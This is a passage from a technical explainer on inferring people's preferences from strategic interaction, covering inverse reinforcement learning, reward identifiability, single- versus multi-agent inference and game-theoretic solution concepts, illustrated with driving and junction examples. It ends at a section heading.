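# Inferring individual preferences from strategic interaction among several people

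## Preferences, games and what an observer sees

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working backwards from what people do to what they want. Most research concerns one person choosing alone. For example, an observer sees a driver pick a route and looks for preferences that would make the choice sensible. But much of what people do is a response to somebody else. A driver who brakes at a junction may dislike speed, or may expect another car not to stop. To tell these explanations apart, an observer needs a model of how the two drivers respond to each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of people whose outcomes depend on one another's choices, provides such models.

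In machine learning, inferring the reward function that would make observed behaviour good or optimal is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The methods for several people reuse most of the techniques for one, so the single decision-maker comes first.

### One person choosing alone

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state after each action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a driver on an empty road, the state might be the car's position and speed, the actions might be to accelerate, brake or hold steady, and the transition function would be the physics of the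 car. The reward is the number the driver is assumed to pursue, added up over time as R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for a good policy. IRL starts from the policy, or from a record long enough to estimate it by counting how often the person takes each action in each state, and searches for the reward. The observer also needs an assumption linking the two, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest assumption is that the person always takes the best action. People make mistakes, however, and many algorithms assume logit choice instead (the IRL literature often calls it Boltzmann rationality):

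P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, meaning the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. The precision β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose braking is worth 2 and holding steady is worth 1. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random. At β = 1 the driver brakes about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

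Logit models differ in how they compute Q. One version assumes that the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. Another, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for randomness in present and future choices, which favours plans that still work after a mistake. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with connections that the traveller might miss. A person prone to error may sensibly take the direct train, even though a perfect planner would not.

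### Why one person's behaviour fits many rewards

Even a perfect record of the policy does not determine the reward, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal because every action is equally good. Logit choice rules that one out, since a person who cared about nothing would choose at random, but other ambiguities remain. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice. Doubling every reward while halving the precision also changes no choice, because only their product enters the formula. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which estimates rewards and precision together for two competing players, therefore fixes the overall size of the reward weights before solving for either.

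A less obvious change that leaves the best behaviour the same is to add shaping terms to the reward. If we add 5 to a driver's true reward for entering a motorway and subtract 5 for leaving it, then, ignoring discounting, every trip that begins and ends on ordinary streets has the same total as before, so the best route stays the best. In general, we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long trajectory the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the person can no longer influence. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such terms never change which policies are optimal. They also proved the converse, that any change to the reward apart from shaping and positive rescaling can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

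How much freedom is left in total? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered this for the maximum-entropy version of logit choice. Choose any number v(s) for each state, to stand for how good it is to be there. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

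Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With ten states and three actions, the reward function has thirty entries. The observer learns three action probabilities in each state, but these must sum to one, so only twenty are independent. Ten numbers remain free, one for each state, and more data from the same environment will not determine them, because an action can be attractive in itself or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the two combined. Any two reward functions that fit the policy differ by what amounts to a shaping term.

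Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless when the reward is used in the environment it was inferred from, but good results are not guaranteed in a new one. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a forecaster who knows only the old rules will get the new behaviour wrong. They also show that the reward is determined up to a constant if the observer sees the same reward pursued under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics or, in some cases, two discount factors. More recent work, such as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starts from that result and examines how to choose the environments so that few demonstrations suffice.

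### Two drivers meet

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A table can show all of this for a two-player game. The table below shows two drivers approaching each other on an unmarked road, where "right" and "left" mean each driver's own right and left. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff and the second is driver 2's.

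| | Driver 2 keeps right | Driver 2 keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs come from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In *Convention for One Thought*, O'Connor (2026) also interprets Lewis's central example as a choice of side on the road. If both drivers keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise each gets 0.

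A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. Driver 1's best response is to keep right if driver 2 keeps right, and to keep left if driver 2 keeps left. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best response, so no player gains by changing only their own action. Both drivers keeping right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, gives the United States and Japan as the respective real cases. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a side. Neither side is better against a driver who does this, so nobody gains by switching, although the drivers fail to match half the time.

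When a group settles on one of several equilibria, that equilibrium is its convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes conventions in Lewis's sense as arbitrary, because another solution would have worked, and self-perpetuating, because nobody has reason to leave this one while the others keep to it. The payoffs in the table include no preference for the right-hand side. Conventions can also benefit some people more than others. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a phone call drops and each person would rather the other paid to ring back. It is an equilibrium for either person to ring while the other waits, and the caller gets 1 while the one who waits gets 2.

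### Games that unfold over time

Real drivers adjust speed and position many times a second, and each adjustment changes what both drivers can do next. A Markov game extends the MDP to this case. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. A Markov game still has states, a discount factor and a starting distribution, but each of the n players has a separate set of actions and a separate reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). The next state and every player's reward depend on what all the players do. A table like the one above is a Markov game with a single step and no state.

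In their survey of IRL, Arora and Doshi (2021) use the merge at a freeway entry ramp to show how recorded trajectories could reveal a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed. They note that most IRL methods would model that driver with an MDP. If the merge is modeled as a Markov game, the state contains the positions and speeds of both cars, and whether a gap opens or closes depends on what both drivers do.

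The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over with policies in place of actions. Write Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for the total discounted reward that player i can expect from state s when player i follows πᵢ and everyone else follows π₋ᵢ. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

This condition can also be read one player at a time. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if everyone else's policy stays fixed, player i faces an ordinary MDP in which the other players' behavior, such as other drivers' habits, is part of the environment. In equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal in the MDP that the others' policies create. That MDP lasts only as long as the others keep behaving the same way, so an observer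 who treats their behavior as a fixed part of the environment can mistake a convention for a preference.

### The inverse problem

Game theory is normally used to predict behaviour from payoffs. The inverse problem is to infer payoffs from behaviour, and stating it properly requires separating what the observer sees, what the observer assumes, and what remains to be inferred.

The observer sees joint behaviour. In a one-shot game this is a list of joint actions, such as a thousand encounters in which both drivers kept right. In a Markov game it is a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and the actions all the players took. In practice the observer has to estimate the players' policies from a finite record, and errors in those estimates carry over into the inferred rewards. Theoretical papers often skip this step by assuming that the observer knows the policies exactly.

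The observer assumes the rest of the game: who the players are, what actions each could have taken, how actions change the state, and how heavily players discount the future. Freihaut and Ramponi call this a Markov game without reward. Many methods also assume a list of features, the measurable things that players might care about. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) write each player's payoff as a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, so that only the weights are unknown. For drivers, the features might include time saved, distance from the other car and harshness of braking. This makes the problem much smaller, but the observer cannot infer a motive that is missing from the list.

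The last assumption is a solution concept, the rule that links the players' payoffs to their joint behaviour, as the behavioural model does for one person. Nash equilibrium is the usual choice. The main alternatives are quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choices, and correlated equilibrium, which allows players to coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

The observer looks for a reward function for each player, R₁ to Rₙ, under which the observed behaviour satisfies the solution concept. With Nash equilibrium, this means finding rewards that make the inequality above hold for every player. This reverses the game theorist's problem, which is to solve the inequality for the policies when the rewards are known.

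The feasible set contains all the rewards that pass the test. It is seldom small, because every ambiguity from the single-person case remains and interaction adds more. In response, *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behaviour from recorded data, looks for one representative set of rewards that makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, and does not claim that this set is the true one. *DIML* (2026) addresses a related problem. It infers a shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, as the rules of a market might, rather than each player's private reward.

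### Where the problem came from

Fu and colleagues list three names for the inverse problem: multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, inverse game theory and the inverse equilibrium problem. The names reflect separate origins. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing optimal behaviour. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s and began estimating games between firms around 1990. By the mid-1990s, they were using product features and sales data to estimate consumers' preferences and firms' costs. Ng and Russell introduced the first machine-learning algorithms for the single-agent problem in 2000.

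Natarajan and colleagues made the first extension to several agents in 2010, but a central controller directed all the agents, so their interests could not conflict. In 2011, Waugh and colleagues posed the inverse equilibrium problem for one-shot games. Work on Markov games with opposed players followed in 2014, and Freihaut and Ramponi described the whole feasible set for Markov games only in 2025.

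### Why it matters for AI

Much of the recent interest comes from artificial intelligence, where developers often cannot write down what they want a system to do. A hand-written reward for driving would have to weigh speed against comfort, courtesy and risk in every situation a car might meet. Developers can instead have the system learn the reward from people's behaviour, and Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for doing so. If the system only has to copy a skill, a wrong reward does no harm as long as the system performs the skill well. If it is meant to learn what people want, the inferred reward has to match their intentions as closely as possible. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can remove all the ambiguity and all the errors in the behavioural model, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Interaction makes this harder, because a system that watches people in traffic or at work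 mostly sees them responding to each other. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned naively from games could explain the demonstrated behaviour and still produce undesirable behaviour when agents pursued them against different players.

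## When single-agent inference mistakes a constraint for a preference

To model an interaction as a game, an observer has to choose a solution concept, and many methods then solve the game again for every set of payoffs they try. Treating everyone else as part of the environment avoids both steps and lets the observer apply ordinary IRL to one person at a time. So the observer first has to decide whether this simpler model is good enough. A good fit to the recorded behaviour doesn't show that it is, because a single-agent model can fit perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

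### Why the simpler model fits

As long as everyone else's policies stay fixed, each player faces an ordinary MDP. To construct it for one driver, i, on a busy road, the observer averages over what the other drivers do:

P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ is the other drivers' actions, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that they take those actions in state s. The first line gives the probability of each next state after driver i acts, and the second gives the average reward for the action. Fu and colleagues call the result the induced MDP. An equilibrium policy is optimal in this MDP, so single-agent IRL can find a reward that fully explains the policy.

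Fu and colleagues used this observation to split one N-player problem into N single-player problems. They first estimate every player's policy from the recordings, for instance by training a model to copy it. Then, for each player in turn, they hold the others at their estimated policies and run single-agent IRL, so no step requires solving a game. They proved that the observed behaviour is an approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards, provided that a policy optimal for each player's learned reward earns about as much as the demonstrator under every reward in the class considered. Mistakes in the estimated policies weaken this guarantee, and the bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to the number of players and to the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to a player with discount factor γ.

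They tried the method on Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one player heads for a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They measured the Nash gap, the most that either player could gain by changing only its own policy. It was 0.011 for the demonstrations, 41.3 for random play, 0.067 for policies trained on the separately learned rewards, and 0.033 for a method that handled both players together. The separate method brought both players close to equilibrium, although it never solved for one. It matched the demonstrations less closely in other respects, with the first player's return averaging −6.50, compared with −3.84 in the demonstrations.

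Because of the averaging, a reward learned this way can depend on the player's own action but not on anyone else's. In a one-shot game, as Fu and colleagues put it, the method recovers a single row of the payoff table, or a blend of rows, corresponding to what the opponents did. The observed behaviour would still be an equilibrium whatever the remaining entries were.

### A driver who would rather keep left

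The recovered row can be far from the preference. Suppose a driver gets 10 for using the same side of the road as everyone else and 1 more for driving on the left, perhaps because the driver learned on that side. The table gives the driver's payoffs.

| | Everyone else keeps right | Everyone else keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps right** | 10 | 0 |
| **Driver keeps left** | 1 | 11 |

The driver lives in a country where everyone else keeps right, so only the first column ever applies. Keeping right pays 10 and keeping left pays 1. If the driver makes logit choices with precision 0.5, the probability of keeping left is

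1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 9)) ≈ 0.011

or about 11 trips in a thousand. An observer with a single-agent model runs the calculation backwards. The odds of right over left are about 90 to 1, the logarithm of 90 is 4.5, and dividing by the precision gives 9. The observer concludes that the driver's reward for keeping right exceeds the reward for keeping left by 9. This reward reproduces the driver's choices exactly, and a million more trips on the same roads would only confirm it. Yet the driver prefers the left by 1. The 9 is the loss of 10 from being on the wrong side of the traffic, less the 1 that the driver would enjoy.

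Now the driver moves to a country where everyone keeps left. An observer who still uses the learned reward predicts that the driver will keep left on 1.1% of trips. The driver actually keeps left on 99.6% of trips, because keeping left now has a reward of 11 and keeping right has a reward of 0.

Adding a reward for being on the same side as the others lets the single-agent model represent the correct explanation, but the observer cannot identify it from the data, because keeping right and matching the others were the same act on every recorded trip. A reward of 10 for matching and 1 for the left fits the record, but so does 9 for matching and nothing for the left, or 20 for matching and 11 for the left. A game model has the same ambiguity, but its payoff table has a second column for when the others keep left. The observer can see that the data leave this column empty and can look for observations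 to fill it, such as trips made under the opposite convention.

The example holds the other drivers fixed, which is reasonable for one driver among millions because a single car doesn't change how everyone else drives. It also ignores the other drivers' mistakes, which matter little here. If they all had the same payoffs and precision, about 1.2% of them would be on the left at any time, and the driver's own chance of being on the left would rise from 1.1% to 1.2%. Holding the other driver fixed is much less safe when two cars meet in a narrow lane and each driver watches what the other is about to do.

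### Yielding, bluffing and refusing to cooperate

The same error can make a driver who gives way look like a driver who is in no hurry. Fu and colleagues showed this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight while the other swerves brings a small gain, and a crash carries a penalty of 10. They used the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight as the demonstration, and learned a reward for each driver separately. The first driver's learned reward was 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did. The second driver's learned reward favoured going straight, also regardless of the other's choice. Under these rewards, the two drivers' preferences do not conflict. If the first driver later meets someone who always gives way, the learned reward predicts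 another swerve, though the driver would do better to go straight.

Bluffing and retaliation can look like tastes too. A poker player bets on weak cards because opponents sometimes fold, but if the observer attaches a reward to the bet itself, the player appears to like betting on weak cards. A shop that answers a rival's price cut with a deeper one may be trying to deter the next cut. If the observer's description of the state leaves out what the rival did last month, the shop appears to like low prices from time to time. With that history included, a single-agent model can represent the deterrence, because the rival's later restraint becomes part of the induced MDP. But the model represents this restraint as part of the environment, so the observer cannot use it to predict how a different rival would respond.

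When two people refuse to cooperate, the mistake is harder to detect. Suppose two colleagues each decide whether to share their notes. If both share, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Both hold back. Given the other's choice, each gets 1 by holding back and would get 0 by sharing, so single-agent inference assigns sharing a reward 1 lower than holding back, as if each colleague disliked sharing. In a single encounter, this reward also predicts the right choice against a colleague who shares, since holding back would then get 4 and sharing only 3. But it wrongly suggests that the two would refuse an agreement binding them both to share, when both want one and would gladly sign it.

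### What happens when the opponents change

Moving the driver to another country tests the learned reward when the other people behave differently. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated auctions. Four bidders made sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder won and paid that bid. On average, the item was worth 1.0 to the first bidder and 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 to the rivals. After learning the first bidder's reward from this auction, the researchers lowered each rival's average value by 1, let the bidders reach a new equilibrium, and measured what a bidder pursuing the learned reward would earn.

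In the new auction, a bidder with the true reward earned 0.464. A bidder with a flexible reward, learned by a neural network with few restrictions, earned 0.366, and one that repeated the bidding strategy from the original auction earned 0.386. The difference between the last two is small compared with the variation between runs, so inferring a reward had no visible benefit over copying the old behaviour. The researchers then built the auction's rules into the reward, so that the winner received the item's value minus the price and only the value had to be learned. That version earned 0.458, almost as much as the true reward. In the original auction, the two learned rewards had been much closer together, at 0.223 and 0.252.

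More data from the same opponents would not necessarily have helped the flexible reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) studied games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower makes logit choices in response. For example, a ranger service sets a patrol schedule and poachers decide where to go. Watching the poachers under one schedule reveals their average payoffs against that schedule, up to a constant, but the service wants to know where they would go if it moved the patrols. Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games, responses to a single policy are not enough for the leader to plan reliably, whichever policy it chooses and however many responses it records. In these games, no algorithm can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss from planning with the learned reward will fall below a certain fixed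 amount.

### Direct comparisons

The results so far concern the weakness of single-agent rewards. Researchers have also spent more than a decade comparing single-agent and multi-agent inference to see whether the multi-agent approach does better in practice.

An early study, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014), put two players on a 4-by-5 grid. The players' positions and possession of the ball gave 800 states. When both players landed on the same square, the ball changed hands with probability 0.6. The researchers supplied both players' policies and inferred player A's rewards in two ways. The single-agent method treated B's policy as part of the environment, while the multi-agent method assumed that each player played the best possible strategy against an equally capable opponent with opposite interests.

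They then tested the two sets of rewards against each other in a version of the game where players could also shoot from a distance. One player planned with the single-agent rewards and the other with the multi-agent rewards, and the sides should have been evenly matched. Over 5,000 rounds, the player with the multi-agent rewards won 100%, 63.23% or 100% of the games that had a winner, depending on which of three sets of prior beliefs about the rewards the researchers started from. That is a large advantage, but the multi-agent method's assumptions described the simulated players exactly, and they would rarely fit real data that well. It is also odd that the most accurate prior beliefs produced as lopsided a result as the vaguest. Lin and colleagues only speculate that the single-agent method lost because it could not fully capture the equilibrium.

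A newer comparison, in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), isolates the difference better. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues started from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that infers how valuable each action is and derives a reward from that. They ran it separately for each agent, then again with one change, letting each agent's value estimate depend on everyone's actions. They also tested their own multi-agent method, MAMQL, and an older one, MA-AIRL. They used three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems alone or earn more by collecting certain gems together; in Overcooked, two cooks make soup; and in Highway, four cars negotiate a junction. The table shows the average reward the learned policies earned, given per agent for Gems.

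| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn with everyone's actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

IQ-Learn did better on every task when it took account of the other agents' actions. The separately trained cooks never delivered any soup. But modeling the interaction does not guarantee a better result, since MA-AIRL also models it and did worse than separate IQ-Learn in Gems and Highway. MAMQL, the most successful method, itself relies on the induced MDP. It averages each agent's values over the others' current policies, as the formulas above do, and then fits a reward that may depend on everyone's actions. All the demonstrations came from trained software agents. The scores measure how well the learned policies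 performed, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the inferred rewards are.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, found a wider gap in a simulation where a robot and a person navigate around each other. The robot's total reward was −20.63 with multi-agent IRL and −101.45 with a conventional method. The gap was smaller in a cooperative combat game, with rewards of 18.89 and 17.56. However, the two methods learned from different demonstrations. The multi-agent method learned from two players who were both pursuing their true rewards, while the conventional method learned from the person's side responding to a partner that was still using its initial guess at a reward. Part of the gap may therefore come from the data, but it is impossible to tell how much from this comparison.

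Evidence from real people is scarcer. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) compares a multi-agent method with classical single-agent IRL on recordings of pedestrians, and reports a more than twofold improvement at a busy intersection on a university campus. Nobody had changed the crowd's habits between learning and testing, so the argument above suggests that a single-agent model might do well. It may have done worse because the induced MDP is exact only if the state includes whatever the other people are reacting to and the observer has a good model of their reactions. Classical single-agent methods often simplify both, which is a serious omission in a dense crowd. Similar comparisons using recorded drivers appear later with the driving data.

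Multi-agent inference can also mistake a constraint for a preference. *MA-UITD* applied a multi-agent method to five pairs of mice that had to reach the same zone of an arena together to earn a reward. In each pair, one animal tended to lead and the other to follow. The inferred rewards suggested that leaders valued particular places, while followers valued being near their partner. But followers might have cared only about the reward and stayed close because they needed their partner to earn it. The analysis was limited to motives based on the animals' positions and the distance between them, and it did not include a single-agent method for comparison. An experimenter could test whether followers like company by watching the same animals in a task where each can earn the reward alone.

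### When a single-agent model is enough

A single-agent model is adequate when the observer only wants to predict behavior and the other people will behave as they did before. A traffic engineer who has observed a road may only want to predict how many cars will use each lane next Tuesday. The engineer doesn't need to know whether drivers avoid the left lane because they dislike it or because lorries fill it, as long as the lorries will be there on Tuesday too.

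The old model can remain useful even if the others don't behave exactly as before. In the driving example, if a share q of the other drivers keeps left, the driver's advantage from keeping left is 20q − 9. When q rises from zero to 5%, the driver's own chance of keeping left rises only from 1.1% to 1.8%, so the old model still works well enough. At 45% the driver is indifferent, and beyond that the old model predicts the wrong side as more likely. Other games may be far more sensitive, so the observer should check how much the person's best action depends on what the others do.

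The observer's own plans can also break the first condition. A company might learn how drivers merge by watching human traffic and then put automated cars on the same road. The cars are new players, and human drivers may start to merge differently once they discover how readily the cars give way. Using the model would then change the habits it was based on and make its predictions less accurate.

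The second condition can fail even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a transport ministry is considering a nationwide switch to driving on the left and wants to know whether the driver in the example would welcome it. Under the single-agent reward, the driver would lose 9, but the driver would actually gain 1 because everyone else would be on the left too.

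## Choosing a model of how people respond to each other

An observer who models an interaction as a game must choose a solution concept to infer the payoffs. This choice determines what the observer assumes about each person's expectations and how well each person responded to them, so an observer can infer very different payoffs from the same record under different concepts.

### One junction, three answers

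Suppose two drivers reach a narrow junction together, neither has priority, and each either goes or waits. A driver gets 0 for waiting, t for going while the other waits, and −10 if both go and have to brake hard. The observer knows the −10 and wants to find t, the value of going first. Over many encounters between similar drivers, each driver goes 20% of the time, independently of the other.

If the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium, they will mix going and waiting only if the two are equally good. Going is worth 0.8t − 0.2 × 10, and waiting is worth 0, so t is 2.5.

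Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes. Every player makes logit choices, given the probabilities with which the others actually choose:

πᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(β · uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(β · uᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ))

Here uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff from action aᵢ when the others follow π₋ᵢ, and β is the precision. At the junction, the log odds of going, log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, must equal β(0.8t − 2). If β is 1, t is 0.77.

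A third observer might doubt that drivers predict each other so accurately. In the simplest model of limited reasoning, called level-1, each driver expects the other to go or wait at random. Going then seems worth 0.5t − 5 to each driver, and logit choice with a precision of 1 gives t = 7.2.

| Solution concept | Chance that the other goes, in the driver's view | Inferred value of going first |
|---|---|---|
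| Nash equilibrium | 20% | 2.5 |
| QRE, precision 1 | 20% | 0.77 |
| Level-1, precision 1 | 50% | 7.2 |

The level-1 drivers overestimate the danger, so they must be very keen to go first if they still go 20% of the time. Under QRE, drivers sometimes go by mistake. If the precision were 0.5 instead of 1, t would be −0.97, and the drivers would rather not go first even when the other waits. These differences matter to a company designing an automated car that always gives way. Drivers in the Nash model would go every time they met this car, while those in the QRE model with a precision of 1 would go only 68% of the time.

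### Equilibrium with and without mistakes

As *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) explains, Nash equilibrium rules out errors in both decisions and beliefs, so each player must correctly anticipate how the others will behave. This assumption is most plausible for experienced people in a stable setting, who have had time to notice and correct their mistakes.

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be slow. The general problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, note that computing a QRE is just as hard. But an observer who only wants to infer the payoffs can often avoid this work. At the junction, the observer could use the recorded 20% as each driver's expectation about the other, and then treat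 each driver's choice as a one-person problem. The observer still has to solve for an equilibrium to predict what people will do after the game changes.

A QRE exists for every finite game and every precision, though there may be more than one. As precision grows, QRE approaches Nash equilibrium. At moderate precision the two can differ greatly, because players make mistakes and also respond to each other's mistakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate this with the traveller's dilemma, in which two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense. In some versions the Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum, while in the logit equilibrium nearly everyone claims close to the maximum. QRE suits settings where people know roughly how others behave but often make small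 mistakes.

### Signals and leaders

A traffic light would let the two drivers share the junction safely. Suppose it shows green to one and red to the other, and each gets green half the time. A driver with a green light gets t by going, and a driver with a red light would get −10 by going, so both obey as long as t is positive. This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability σ for each combination of actions such that nobody gains by departing from their part. For every player i, every action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

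Σ_a₋ᵢ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

If t is 2.5, each driver's average payoff per encounter is 1.25 with the light and 0 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize. The players need to know only what their own signal implies about the others' actions. They may not need a visible signal, since people who keep adjusting to their past regrets also end up in the set of correlated equilibria. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues therefore consider correlated equilibrium well suited to traffic, where drivers continually adapt to one another. Computers can also find a correlated equilibrium quickly, because the conditions form a linear program, a standard type of problem. But an observer who assumes this kind of equilibrium may learn less, because drivers who obey the light reveal only that t is not negative.

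Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also study a noisy process in which each player makes a logit response to what the other did last time. Players need to know only the last outcome and their own payoffs, and the process settles into a single long-run pattern. If the same two drivers kept meeting at the junction and behaved this way with a precision of 1, the 20% rate would imply a t of −1.1. When the other had waited last time, each driver would go only a quarter of the time, which is too seldom for people who want to go first.

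In Stackelberg play, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. If r(x) is the follower's response to strategy x, the leader chooses the x that maximises u_L(x, r(x)), where u_L is the leader's payoff. The follower may make the best response or a logit choice, but the leader has to know enough about the follower's payoffs to predict it. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, note that a leader facing a perfectly rational follower can find the best commitment with a single linear program. The model suits the earlier example of rangers and poachers, or an online shop that posts prices. At the junction, the leader would go and the follower would wait, so Stackelberg play with perfect responses cannot explain the 64% of encounters in which both drivers wait.

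A follower's mistakes can help the observer. If the follower always makes the best response, the observer learns only which action is best, but logit choices also reveal how much better it is. Wu and colleagues point out that if a follower making logit choices picks two actions almost equally often, their payoffs must be close.

### Limited reasoning and mistaken beliefs

Level-k models assume that players reason a fixed number of steps, rather than having accurate expectations of each other. A level-0 player usually chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-k player responds to players at level k − 1. If t is 2.5 and nobody makes mistakes, level-1 drivers at the junction wait, because going when the other driver chooses at random loses 3.75 on average. Level-2 drivers expect the other to wait, so they go. If 80% of drivers were level-1 and 20% were level-2,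 drivers would go 20% of the time for any t between 0 and 10.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of players at all lower levels, weighted by how common each level is. Quantal level-k adds logit choice to the level-k model. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) derives the cognitive hierarchy model from a version of QRE in which players underestimate how well others respond.

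These models need little computation, because a few rounds of responses replace the search for mutually consistent behaviour. They suit people facing a situation for the first time. Their weak point is the starting rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Level-0 Meta-Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, observe that the modeller can choose any level-0 behaviour that makes sense for the setting. In traffic, a driver who holds a steady speed may be a better starting point than one who acts at random, but switching between them would also alter the inferred payoffs.

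People may also reason well about the wrong game. All the models so far can assume that players know each other's payoffs, yet strangers on a road have to guess them. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) drops this assumption. Each player has their own estimate of everyone's objectives and plays the equilibrium of the game they believe they are in. ("Level-2" here refers to inferring people's estimates of each other and not to two steps of reasoning.)

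In the junction example's Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each goes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and waiting. A driver who thinks the other's value of going first is t̂ therefore goes with probability t̂/(10 + t̂), so a driver who goes 20% of the time believes the other's value is 2.5. If both values are actually 1 but each driver thinks the other's is 2.5, an observer who assumes the drivers know each other's values will infer 2.5 for each.

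The more realistic model, in which players' beliefs can differ, is harder to estimate because the observer has to solve a separate game for each player's beliefs. Even in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which are particularly convenient to work with, the fitting problem is non-convex, so a search may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The richer model also includes shared knowledge as a special case, so it can never fit the same data worse, and a better fit is therefore weak evidence for it. Some estimators, based on theory of mind, also track how players revise their beliefs as they watch each other.

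### How people play in the laboratory

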